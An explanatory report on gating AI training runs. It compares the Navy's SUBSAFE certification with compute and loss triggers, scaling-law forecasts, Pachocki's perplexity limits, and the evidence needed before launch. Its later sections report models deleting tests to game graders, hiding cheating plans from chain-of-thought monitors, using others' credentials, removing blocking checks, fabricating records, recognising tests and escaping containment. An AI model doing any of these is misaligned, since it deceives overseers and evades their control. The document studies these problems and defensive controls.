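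The Navy has published more about how it decides whether the rest of a submarine is safe to dive. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher, which had recently left the shipyard, sank during a deep-diving trial off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. According to a House resolution in the Congressional Record (2003), the loss led to SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, which began in December 1963.

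Investigators never established the cause with certainty. In the Navy's usual reconstruction, a brazed pipe joint failed at depth and sprayed seawater over electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to surface by forcing air into the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air lines. During the preceding yard period, workers had used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of roughly 3,000 such joints and found 14% substandard. At that rate, Thresher would have had about 400 bad joints. The yard had tested the joints on the condition that the work would not delay the submarine, and she went to sea without a full inspection.

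SUBSAFE is meant to keep the sea out of the hull and, if that fails, to get the submarine back to the surface. The Navy draws a certification boundary around the parts that serve this purpose, which are the pressure hull, the piping and fittings exposed to sea pressure, the valves that stop flooding and the system that empties the ballast tanks. The reactor, the weapons and fire protection come under other programs. The narrow boundary lets the Navy apply very strict rules to these parts without applying them to the whole submarine.

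For everything inside the boundary, the Navy requires objective quality evidence about the design, material, fabrication and testing. This means recorded facts that are based on observation, measurement or testing and that someone else can verify. For a valve, the evidence might include the approved drawing, the chemical analysis of the metal, the inspection record for each weld and the result of a pressure test. A welder's good reputation does not count as evidence. If a record is missing, the yard must test the part again, replace it or get formal approval to depart from the requirement, even if the original work was perfect.

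Navy auditors examine the records of each new or overhauled submarine before it may dive without restriction, and they audit the shipyards separately. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), from a project comparing NASA's safety practices with the Navy's, records plans for NASA staff to observe one of these certification audits. The Navy clears the submarine for sea trials, which include a dive to test depth, the greatest depth at which it may normally operate. It authorizes unrestricted operations only after the crew has completed the trials and the yard has resolved any safety problems the trials revealed. SUBSAFE also separates the people responsible for cost and schedule from the engineers and safety staff who must agree.

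### How certification lapses

Certification applies to the submarine in a particular condition, so it can lapse when that condition changes. If a mechanic opens a certified pipe joint, the evidence for that joint no longer describes what is on board. Under the Navy's re-entry control process, the crew or yard must have written authorization that defines the work before anyone disturbs a part inside the boundary. Workers then record each step, test whatever they touched and gather new evidence for it. Finishing the record restores certification for that part, and the evidence for the rest of the submarine remains valid during the work.

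Parts also wear out when nobody works on them, so the Navy sets a schedule of inspections and tests that the crew must complete for the submarine to keep its permission to dive to test depth. When evidence is missing or overdue, the Navy can limit the submarine's depth instead of keeping it in port.

### The program's record

In testimony to a House committee in October 2003, published by SpaceRef, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan said the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Sullivan was then responsible for ship design at the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which runs the program. NAVSEA makes the same claim, and Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who had chaired the program's oversight committee, made it for the program's first 50 years. All three are Navy sources, but the loss of a submarine would be hard to conceal.

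The usual qualification is USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. She was not certified, and Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but the cause is still disputed. An account reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999) says she was in poor condition after a reduced overhaul. Two months before her loss, her captain drafted an emergency request for repairs, warning about the state of her hull. Leaking valves had limited her to 300 feet, compared with 500 feet under the SUBSAFE restrictions of the time and 700 feet before the Thresher disaster. If leaks contributed to the sinking, her loss would be evidence for the program and against postponing it on a submarine that the Navy wanted at sea.

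SUBSAFE's record is strong, but it does not show how much certification contributed. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Only three were lost after the Second World War, so the rate had already fallen before SUBSAFE existed, and submarine design and training continued to improve afterward. The record also covers only hazards inside the SUBSAFE boundary, so it does not count the loss of USS Miami, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in dry dock in 2012.

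The Navy has also had to repair the program. In 1984 the Naval Sea Systems Command ordered a thorough evaluation to check that discipline had not slipped, and in 1985 it created an independent submarine safety and quality assurance office. "It only takes a moment to fail," Sullivan told the committee. When there have been no recent disasters, staff have little to remind them why they keep the records.

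### Evidence fixed in advance, and approval that expires

Both DOE and the Navy decide what evidence they need before they know what a review will find. A developer could do the same by agreeing on a list of evidence for each launch before preparation begins, and by accepting only records that an outsider could check. For example, if the list requires proof that the training cluster cannot reach the internet, objective quality evidence would include the network configuration, a log of the attempts to break out, the date, and the name of the person who ran the test, whereas a signed statement from the head of security would only be an assurance.

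This rule suits some parts of a training run better than others. Engineers know what a sound weld looks like and how much pressure a valve must withstand, but they have no such standard for judging, before training, how a model will behave. The developer can demand strict evidence about weight security, network isolation, monitoring and staffing. For the model's future behavior, it will have to accept weaker evidence and label it as such.

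Expiry is harder to copy, because a training run changes the model's weights continuously. If every change ended the approval, it would lapse almost as soon as the run began. SUBSAFE avoids a similar problem by defining which parts its rules cover. A developer could cover the network configuration, the tools available to the model, the monitoring software, access to the weights and the approved amount of compute. Anyone who changed one of these would need written authorization, and approval for that part would lapse until someone had retested it. Evidence about the model's behavior would need a different limit, such as expiring after a set amount of further training.

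Re-entry control might have helped with the configuration error that gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access in September 2026, but only if someone had introduced the error through a change they recognized as inside the boundary. It would not catch a mistake present from the start, so there is reason to schedule inspections as well. The interval between them would have to be shorter than DOE's 24 months, which would span several generations of AI models.

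A developer could also adapt the Navy's depth limits by letting a run continue without tools or outside connections while staff replaced the missing evidence. Scorpion was still at sea under restriction and without certification five years after Thresher sank, so a restricted approval needs an expiry date too.

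## Deciding which runs need approval and predicting what they will produce

SUBSAFE works partly because the Navy limited it to a narrow set of parts. An AI developer needs to limit its approval process in the same way, because a large company starts too many training runs, mostly small experiments, for a committee to review them all. The developer needs a trigger, which is a test that staff apply to a planned run to find out whether it requires approval.

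The rule for requiring approval can use something the training plan fixes, such as the amount of compute, or something staff predict from the plan, such as how capable the model will be. Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Danger depends far more on the model's abilities, which staff have to forecast before launch with only the plan as evidence.

### Triggers that count compute

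The simplest rule is to require approval for any run planned to use more than a set number of FLOP. Staff can calculate a run's planned compute from the number of chips and the schedule, and an outsider can check it against the size of the cluster. The European Union and California have laws with compute thresholds.

A team can stay under such a threshold without lying by splitting one run into several. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the team wants to spend 3 × 10^26. It can train for 7.5 × 10^25, save a checkpoint, and launch a "new" run from the latest checkpoint three more times. None of the four runs reaches the threshold. Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold. If a discovery halves the compute needed for a given result, a team can stay under the threshold while getting results that used to take up to twice that much compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares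 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

Splitting a run to stay under a compute threshold doesn't work if the rule counts compute over the model's whole history. A 2023 proposal on the forum LessWrong, which aimed to prevent accidents during training, counted every computation behind a run, including the training of any base model and of any model that had written some of the training data. Only text that provably existed before September 2021 was exempt. To settle disputes over number formats, the proposal converted all computation to "standard FLOPs," with an 8-bit floating-point multiplication counting as 1, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3.

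That proposal had two thresholds. Outside inspectors had to oversee any run above the lower one. A run above the higher one was forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board found its safety mechanisms convincing and every party to the international rules agreed. Both thresholds would rise slightly each day to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ended. A vote of international experts could lower them quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient.

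A lifetime compute threshold is hard to evade but also hard to administer. A web page collected in 2026 may contain text that a chatbot wrote, and nobody can trace the compute behind it. The threshold also applies too often, because once a base model has exceeded it, every later adjustment exceeds it too, even a few minutes of training to correct formatting.

The first safety policies at Anthropic and OpenAI tied model testing to relative increases in effective compute. Effective compute is adjusted for better methods, so a run that uses the same chips twice as efficiently counts double. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase, even partway through training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for them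 after every twofold increase and after major algorithmic breakthroughs. Neither policy's triggers required anyone to approve a launch. Both companies have since rewritten these policies.

A threshold set as a multiple of an earlier model's compute rises with the frontier, unlike a fixed number. However, the team that wants the run usually estimates the efficiency gain, and if it puts the gain at 1.9 when the truth is 2.1, the run stays under a twofold limit. The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the previous run, a developer could triple its compute repeatedly without reaching a fourfold trigger. If the baseline is the last model the developer evaluated, the second tripling makes a ninefold increase and the trigger applies. The developer could still reset the baseline with a quick, shallow evaluation, so the policy has to define what counts as an evaluation.

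### Triggers based on abilities and access

A developer can also require approval when its staff expect a model to reach a certain capability level or to fall below a certain perplexity. This is closer to what matters, but a team can avoid review with a low forecast, even an honest one. If the forecast is too low, the run that most needed review won't get it. Staff would also have to study a run closely to learn whether it needs close study. A developer could deal with this by making a quick forecast for every run above a modest size and requiring a full review whenever the pessimistic end of the forecast crosses the approval threshold.

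None of these triggers suits reinforcement learning very well. Much of an RL run's compute goes into generating attempts, and teams may differ over whether to count the compute used by the models that grade them. RL compute also has a different effect from pretraining compute. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before answering), shows a test score rising from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in RL compute. Letting such models use a hundred times as much compute while answering has commonly raised scores from about 20% to 80%, and counts of training compute don't include that compute.

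The larger difficulty is that the danger of an RL run depends on what the model can access. The configuration error that gave an OpenAI research model internet access in September 2026 had nothing to do with the size of the run. A developer can therefore keep a list of what a model in training can access and require approval for any addition, such as a network connection, real passwords, contact with other AI agents or the ability to send messages to people. The list has to stay short because RL teams constantly add new tasks, and if each one needed a signature, the signers would soon stop reading the requests.

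An access trigger can miss a team widening access in steps that each look harmless, such as connecting the model to a server that supplies software packages and can itself fetch files from the internet. It also misses changes that nobody notices. OpenAI's staff had not decided to give the research model internet access in September, so nobody would have asked for approval.

The following table applies five triggers to hypothetical runs. The developer's last evaluated model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and the thresholds for planned and lifetime compute are also 10^26 FLOP.

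| Planned run | Planned compute | Lifetime compute | Fourfold effective compute | Lower forecast loss | New access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, same method | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| RL on the last model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with internet access for the first time | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New pretraining at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a method six times as efficient | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
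| Small model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, trained on text the last model wrote | No | Yes, if the count includes the last model | No | No | No |
| Brief formatting fix to the last model at 10^21 FLOP | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the formatting fix could safely skip review. Planned compute is still the easiest figure to check, but it would select only one of the other four runs for review.

A combination of tests works better. Suppose a run needs approval if it adds more than 1% to a lifetime total above 10^26 FLOP, if staff forecast a lower loss than the last evaluated model's, or if it brings new access. That rule covers the first four runs and exempts the formatting fix. A team could still avoid approval by splitting a long RL run into slices of less than 1%, so staff would have to add up all the slices since the last approval.

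### Forecasting the loss of a run

Loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. For each token, or fragment of text, the software records the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is the average of these values. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

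When developers train models of increasing size with the same method and similar data, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. They call this a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = L0 + a(C/C0)^−b

where C is the compute of the run, C0 is a reference amount, and a and b are constants that the developer finds by fitting the curve to small runs. L0 is the floor. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can foresee every word of a text.

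Suppose that L0 = 1.5, a = 1, b = 0.1 and C0 = 10^22 FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| 10^24 | 0.63 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 10^26 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 6.7 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.37 and the next by 0.23. A team that had made precursor runs of up to 10^24 FLOP could use the curve to forecast a loss of 1.90 for a run of 10^26 FLOP. This forecast serves the same purpose as the estimated critical position in a reactor startup.

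The floor is the weakest part of the forecast because the team never observes it directly. A second curve with L0 = 1.7, a = 0.8 and b = 0.134 gives the same loss as the first at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and differs by only 0.007 at 10^23, which a team could easily mistake for noise. At 10^26, the second curve gives 1.93 instead of 1.90. Another precursor run at 10^25 would help tell the curves apart, since they differ by 0.016 there, but it would use a tenth as much compute as the main run.

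The team must then choose a tolerance band before launch. A band of 0.02 on either side of 1.90 is only about 1% each way, but on the first curve a run would need 1.7 times the compute to reach 1.88. Doubling the compute, the increase at which OpenAI's 2023 policy called for new tests, lowers the loss by only about 0.027. With a much wider band, a run could therefore stay within tolerance and still be as strong as one that needed separate approval.

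If the loss falls below the predicted band, an unrecognized improvement in the method may have helped the model learn more than planned, or test text may have leaked into the training data and made the model look better than it is. In either case, the approvers judged a different model from the one being trained, and the run should pause at a checkpoint until staff have explained the gap.

A loss above the band more often means a fault, such as corrupted data or a bad setting. This is less alarming, but it also shows that the precursor runs did not represent the large one. Staff then need to recheck any other predictions they drew from those runs, including predictions about safety.

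Staff who want to compare the loss with a forecast during the run need a separate curve, because the scaling law predicts the final loss of a finished run. A model's loss often drops noticeably near the end, when the training software makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights.

### The record of loss forecasts

The best-known early example of such a prediction is in OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The actual loss was very close to the prediction. However, OpenAI didn't disclose the size of the run, so outsiders couldn't check the calculation.

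Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, made a forecast that is easier to check because it published the prediction before the large run finished, a practice called preregistration. The run used 10^23 FLOP to train a model of 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models in the series, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the run. On the invented curve above, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to about 10% more or less compute.

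Marin then tried a different design, with only 16 billion of its 129 billion weights active at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252. The actual loss was lower, which pleased the team, but a safety reviewer would worry about a model that does better than predicted. Both runs used about 1/3,000 of the compute of the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run described earlier, and nobody outside the largest companies can test how well such forecasts hold at that size.

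The precursor runs also need more care than they usually get. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models of up to 268 million. At each size, they varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried. They found no scaling law with 4 combinations, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models were more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

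A developer that tuned its smallest runs carelessly would therefore tend to see a steeper curve than the true one. Lourie and colleagues caution that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the tuning is good. So the written forecast for a launch gate should include how many settings the team tried at each size, just as the staff at Summer should have recorded which xenon history they used.

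### Abilities are harder to predict

Loss matters to a reviewer only as a guide to what the model can do, but abilities often follow no simple curve as models grow. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, performance scaled reliably on as few as 39% of tasks. The GPT-4 report describes similarly mixed results. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a coding test from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute, but GPT-4 reversed the trend on a reasoning task where earlier models had done worse as they grew.

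Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. But the method needs past scores, and there are none for a dangerous ability that has not yet appeared.

Scores are hard to predict on tests where small models score zero, because those zeros don't show when larger models will start to improve. Marin measures the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which can rise smoothly even while the model gets every question wrong. It then converts that probability into a score using a second curve fitted to other models.

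van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test easier instead. They gave models part of a worked solution, such as its opening lines or a copy with some of the words blanked out, and varied how much they revealed. On a set of school math problems, Marin's models scored near zero without help until about 10^22 FLOP of training. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scored above 7%. More help worked much like more compute, so the team could fit a single curve to both and then read off the score with no help at all.

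In the best case, the hints came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced each word the smaller models wrote. The prediction from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP was then within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% that a model trained with 10^23 FLOP actually scored. A standard curve fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when models of up to 10^22 FLOP were included. Across several model families and three math and knowledge tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

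A safety team could try this with a dangerous skill, for instance by revealing some of the steps of a network break-in to a series of small models. van Adrichem and colleagues expect the method to extend to long tasks with tools, but they tested it only on questions with known answers. The method also can't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test. Half of their forecasts were off by more than 4.3 points, which might be too much if approval depended on whether a model would succeed at something even once.

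There is some evidence that loss and ability move together more closely than these results suggest. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models with the same perplexity and pretraining data have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design and settings. The data condition is hard to meet because developers change their data often and regard it as one of their main advantages.

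The link is also empirical, with no mathematical guarantee. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model can have low perplexity on a sequence and still predict it incorrectly. For example, a model that always gives the right word a probability of 45% and one wrong word 55% has a perplexity of 2.2, but its top guess is never right. A model that gives the right word 99% in nine cases out of ten and 0.01% in the tenth is right 90% of the time, but its perplexity is worse, at 2.5.

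### Reinforcement learning and misbehavior

Forecasting the results of RL runs is a newer field. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports curves that accurately predicted runs with up to 100 times more training compute, for agents playing two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. A rating based on comparisons between agents, like a chess player's, was much more predictable than the average game score. In Craftax, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, so a developer would have to watch for surprises even in a game. These agents were not language models, and the curves predicted their skill at the game, not whether they would cheat.

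There is even less evidence that misbehavior can be predicted. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that they could forecast rare harmful responses across a thousand times more queries than they had tested. They measured how likely each test query was to produce the harmful response, then extrapolated from the queries most likely to do so. This method is useful before a release, but it requires a finished model.

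When a training run launches, staff can predict its results only from earlier models, which can be misleading. Astra had a clean record in OpenAI's simulated cybersecurity test, but its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more prone to exceed its authority.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Developers might be able to use loss to set limits on training, since it is the one result they can forecast well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such limits in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. He also wants developers to agree on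 how to evaluate the next generation of models, and how to attack the safety cases for them, before anyone uses such a model.

His main worry is that AI systems will speed up research on pretraining itself. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when one model suddenly began to solve many of them. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. OpenAI's pretraining loss already fell much faster in 2026. He attributes most of that to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

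To support the proposal, OpenAI published its internal loss figures for the first time. It reports them as log-perplexity (another name for the loss) on its own codebase. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
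| Model that began solving open math problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

These numbers are much lower than the invented ones above, partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki also expects that in the next range, current methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will more often recognize that they are being tested. If so, a smaller precursor model's good behavior under test would be weaker evidence about how a larger one would behave.

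Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The first is that developers use different test data and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently, which adds to the problem. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token with tokens that average 4 bytes of text, and another has a loss of 2.4 nats with tokens that average 5 bytes. The second model is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token, because its loss per byte is 0.69 bits, compared with 0.72 for the first.

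Developers can solve this by cooperating. Microsoft, which uses the same tokens as OpenAI, soon tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set and announced a log-perplexity of 0.819, according to Mowshowitz. It suggested that developers that use different tokens could report bits per byte. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

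Pachocki also accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the floor. As models approach it, their loss will fall by smaller amounts, and each step will correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. Limits spaced at equal steps of perplexity would therefore grow too far apart in intelligence. A developer could space them by distance from the floor instead, but as the two invented curves above show, a floor is hard to locate from small runs.

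Perplexity's most important weakness for a gate is that it leaves out progress after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's curve. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and use tools. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed almost all of that progress.

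The proposal would also give developers a reason to report high perplexity, whereas they now gain by reporting low perplexity because it suggests a strong model. A company could raise its reported figure by testing on unusually difficult text or by measuring an early checkpoint, so somebody outside the company would need to run the test. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki gave no level or date for the first limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, he also did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

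Even so, a loss limit is one of the few limits that a company could apply before a run starts. A capability limit takes effect when someone tests the model, but a developer can forecast the loss from precursor runs. Suppose the limit were 1.90 and the forecast were 1.91, plus or minus 0.02. The forecast range would extend below 1.90, so a cautious rule would treat the run as crossing the limit.

### What a forecast can and can't justify

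The main objection is that developers can predict a model's loss but not its dangerous abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki says much the same about the past, and he doesn't claim to know which abilities will appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70. An approver could therefore have an accurate forecast of a model's loss without knowing whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network.

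*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026), a short post by an individual engineer, makes the related complaint that perplexity can't show what an agent will do with real credentials. O'Shei would rather test in isolated environments whether models complete tasks and respect the limits on their permissions. Those are better tests of danger, but before a training run launches, a developer can run them only on precursors and earlier models.

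Approvers can use a loss forecast to judge whether a planned model will stay within the range they have already tested, although the forecast can't show what abilities a model beyond that range would have. Suppose a company has thoroughly tested a model with a loss of 1.90 and now plans another run on the same data. If the forecast is 1.95, with a band of 0.02, the finding that models with equal perplexity have equal abilities gives some reason to expect no new ones from pretraining, and the approvers can rely on the earlier tests. If the forecast is 1.85, they have no such evidence. They should then assume that the model may acquire dangerous abilities and ask whether the containment would hold if it did. Reactor designers similarly analyze an accident worse than any they expect, which is why the Summer event stayed within that plant's safety analysis.

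The reply applies only to pretraining, since RL and new tools can add abilities without changing the loss, and only if the data stays the same. A company at the frontier also trains its largest models to reach a lower loss than before, so its most important runs will nearly always fall outside the range of losses where models' abilities are already known. For those runs, the forecast can still help staff notice that something has gone wrong, but approval has to depend mostly on the security of the cluster, the strength of the containment and the quality of the monitoring.

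## The evidence required before launch

Before signing off on a training run, an approver needs evidence that its security, containment and monitoring will work, and that the run will not teach the model to cheat. OpenAI published guidelines listing such evidence on September 28, 2026, eight days after a research model in training reached the internet. The guidelines call for safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, so they cover restarts and runs already underway as well as new ones.

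The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices such as approvals and dissent reports, and investigations of incidents. An approver can use the technical part as a list of things to ask for. According to The Indian Express, it applies only to RL training and does not cover the use of a model inside or outside the company. Pretraining needs its own, shorter list.

### From test results to an argument

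OpenAI treats the documentation as a minimum and a full safety case as the goal. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objective, which is the outcome the developer must achieve; the arguments that the developer has achieved it; the evidence for those arguments; and the scope, which is the conditions under which the arguments hold. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

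Good test results alone do not meet this definition, because the developer must also explain why they are good enough. A reviewer can try to disprove a claim about an outcome, such as "The model cannot reach the internet from the sandbox," whereas "We tested the sandbox with the best available methods" describes a process.

In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Direct testing cannot show that a system stays below that level. If n independent trials produce no failures, a common statistical rule puts the true failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event. The safety case must instead combine evidence about many smaller claims, and reviewers must check the reasoning that connects those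 claims as carefully as the tests.

### Tasks and graders

An RL run strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Suppose a model has to repair a program, and the grader runs tests on the result. A model that deletes the failing test scores as well as one that fixes the fault, so training makes deletion more likely, perhaps in other tasks too. OpenAI's first line of defense is to stop rewarding such behavior. It recommends that both AI agents and staff review the training data, and that developers tune graders to penalize attempts to exploit a task. Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines also lists analysis of earlier runs, which is useful because models in those runs have already found flaws that reviewers missed.

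A signer should ask how many tasks people read. If staff read a random 2,000 of a run's 400,000 tasks and find no faults, up to 0.15% of the tasks (600) could still be faulty by the 3/n rule. RL reinforces whatever works over many attempts at each task, so 600 faulty tasks are enough to teach the model to cheat. Automated review can cover every task, but it catches only the faults that the reviewing agents recognize.

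OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not have access to a model's chain of thought. The chain of thought often reveals that a model plans to cheat. But if a grader lowers the score for containing such a plan, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. Training does not distinguish between these, so the developer may lose its best warning of misbehavior.

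Under this rule, the grader evaluates only the model's actions, so it will miss some cheating that the reasoning would have exposed, and the model will be rewarded for it. Developers can accept this because a separate monitor still checks the reasoning. But staff can easily break this separation by accident. If they discard the attempts the monitor flags and train on the rest, the monitor has become a grader. The launch evidence should therefore cover the grader's code and everything else that affects which attempts the model learns from.

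### Behavior under test

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence about a model's behavior. Fixed tests measure known failures, such as getting around restrictions, misleading users, exceeding permissions or carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents. Records from training and internal use cover a wider range of situations, but they contain only the failures that monitors detect. Auditor agents look for new failures by changing the task, watching how the model responds and adapting their next attempt.

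These audits have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, staff confirm the finding and build a new test for it. OpenAI plans to make these audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. They suit that purpose better than fixed tests because an auditor looks for reasons to doubt the safety claim.

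All of this evidence is weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI measured the effect in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymized records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use.

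This result is surprising because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well. Hsu and Arnesen attribute it to the models guessing wrongly about what the test measured. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they matched the tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models.

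An approver can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behavior is somewhat worse than the score, because it can also be better. The scores still helped in comparing models, since those that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommends tracking test awareness and setting thresholds that would block a run. The study shows that these thresholds are hard to choose. Mentions of being tested appeared in the six models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. A 50% limit on the test-case rate would have blocked all six models, and a limit near zero is unrealistic because such mentions appear even in real cases. It makes more sense to limit the gap between the two rates.

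The threshold also depends on the rule about graders. Staff count signs of test awareness in what the model writes. If training has taught the model to keep its suspicions out of its reasoning, the count will fall even though the awareness remains.

### Layered containment

In its November post, OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Along with the safety review before each new stage, it evaluates whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. It has also concluded that, for now, developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

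OpenAI describes three layers of containment. Sandboxes restrict what the model's programs may do, virtual machines separate those programs from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet. By August, OpenAI had begun to require that no single compromise open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It was also removing vulnerable shared services and reducing the number of accounts with permanent privileges.

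The main weakness of layered defenses is that the layers may not fail independently. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get through one layer and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is probably below 1 in 1,000 per attempt. If three layers each meet that standard and fail independently, the combined chance is below 1 in a billion. But a single administrator's account or configuration file may control two of them, and then one mistake removes both. A signer should ask for tests in which staff deliberately switch off the inner layers and check whether the outer one still holds.

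Zero successes in 3,000 escape attempts is also weaker evidence that containment will hold against a model than that it will withstand random breakdowns. A model may learn from earlier failed attempts, and a more capable model may find a route that its predecessor could not. OpenAI therefore recommends repeatedly attacking the containment with checkpoints from frontier runs, after a safety analysis of the test. The analysis is necessary because the test involves asking a strong model to escape.

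OpenAI reported in its October post on its offline environments that such testing found weaknesses. This is to be expected, and a safety file that listed none would suggest that the testing was not very thorough. A reviewer needs to know whether staff have repaired each weakness and repeated the attack afterward.

Offline training also makes the model's behavior harder to test. Programming tasks need software libraries and web pages, so an offline cluster has to store copies of them. OpenAI recommends attacking the services that provide these copies too. The copies can be incomplete or inconsistent, and OpenAI has found that its more capable models notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses and take them as signs of a test. Cutting off the internet may therefore increase test awareness. Live access is still worse, but the signers should expect this effect and consider the evidence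 of isolation together with the results of behavioral tests.

### Monitoring and permanent records

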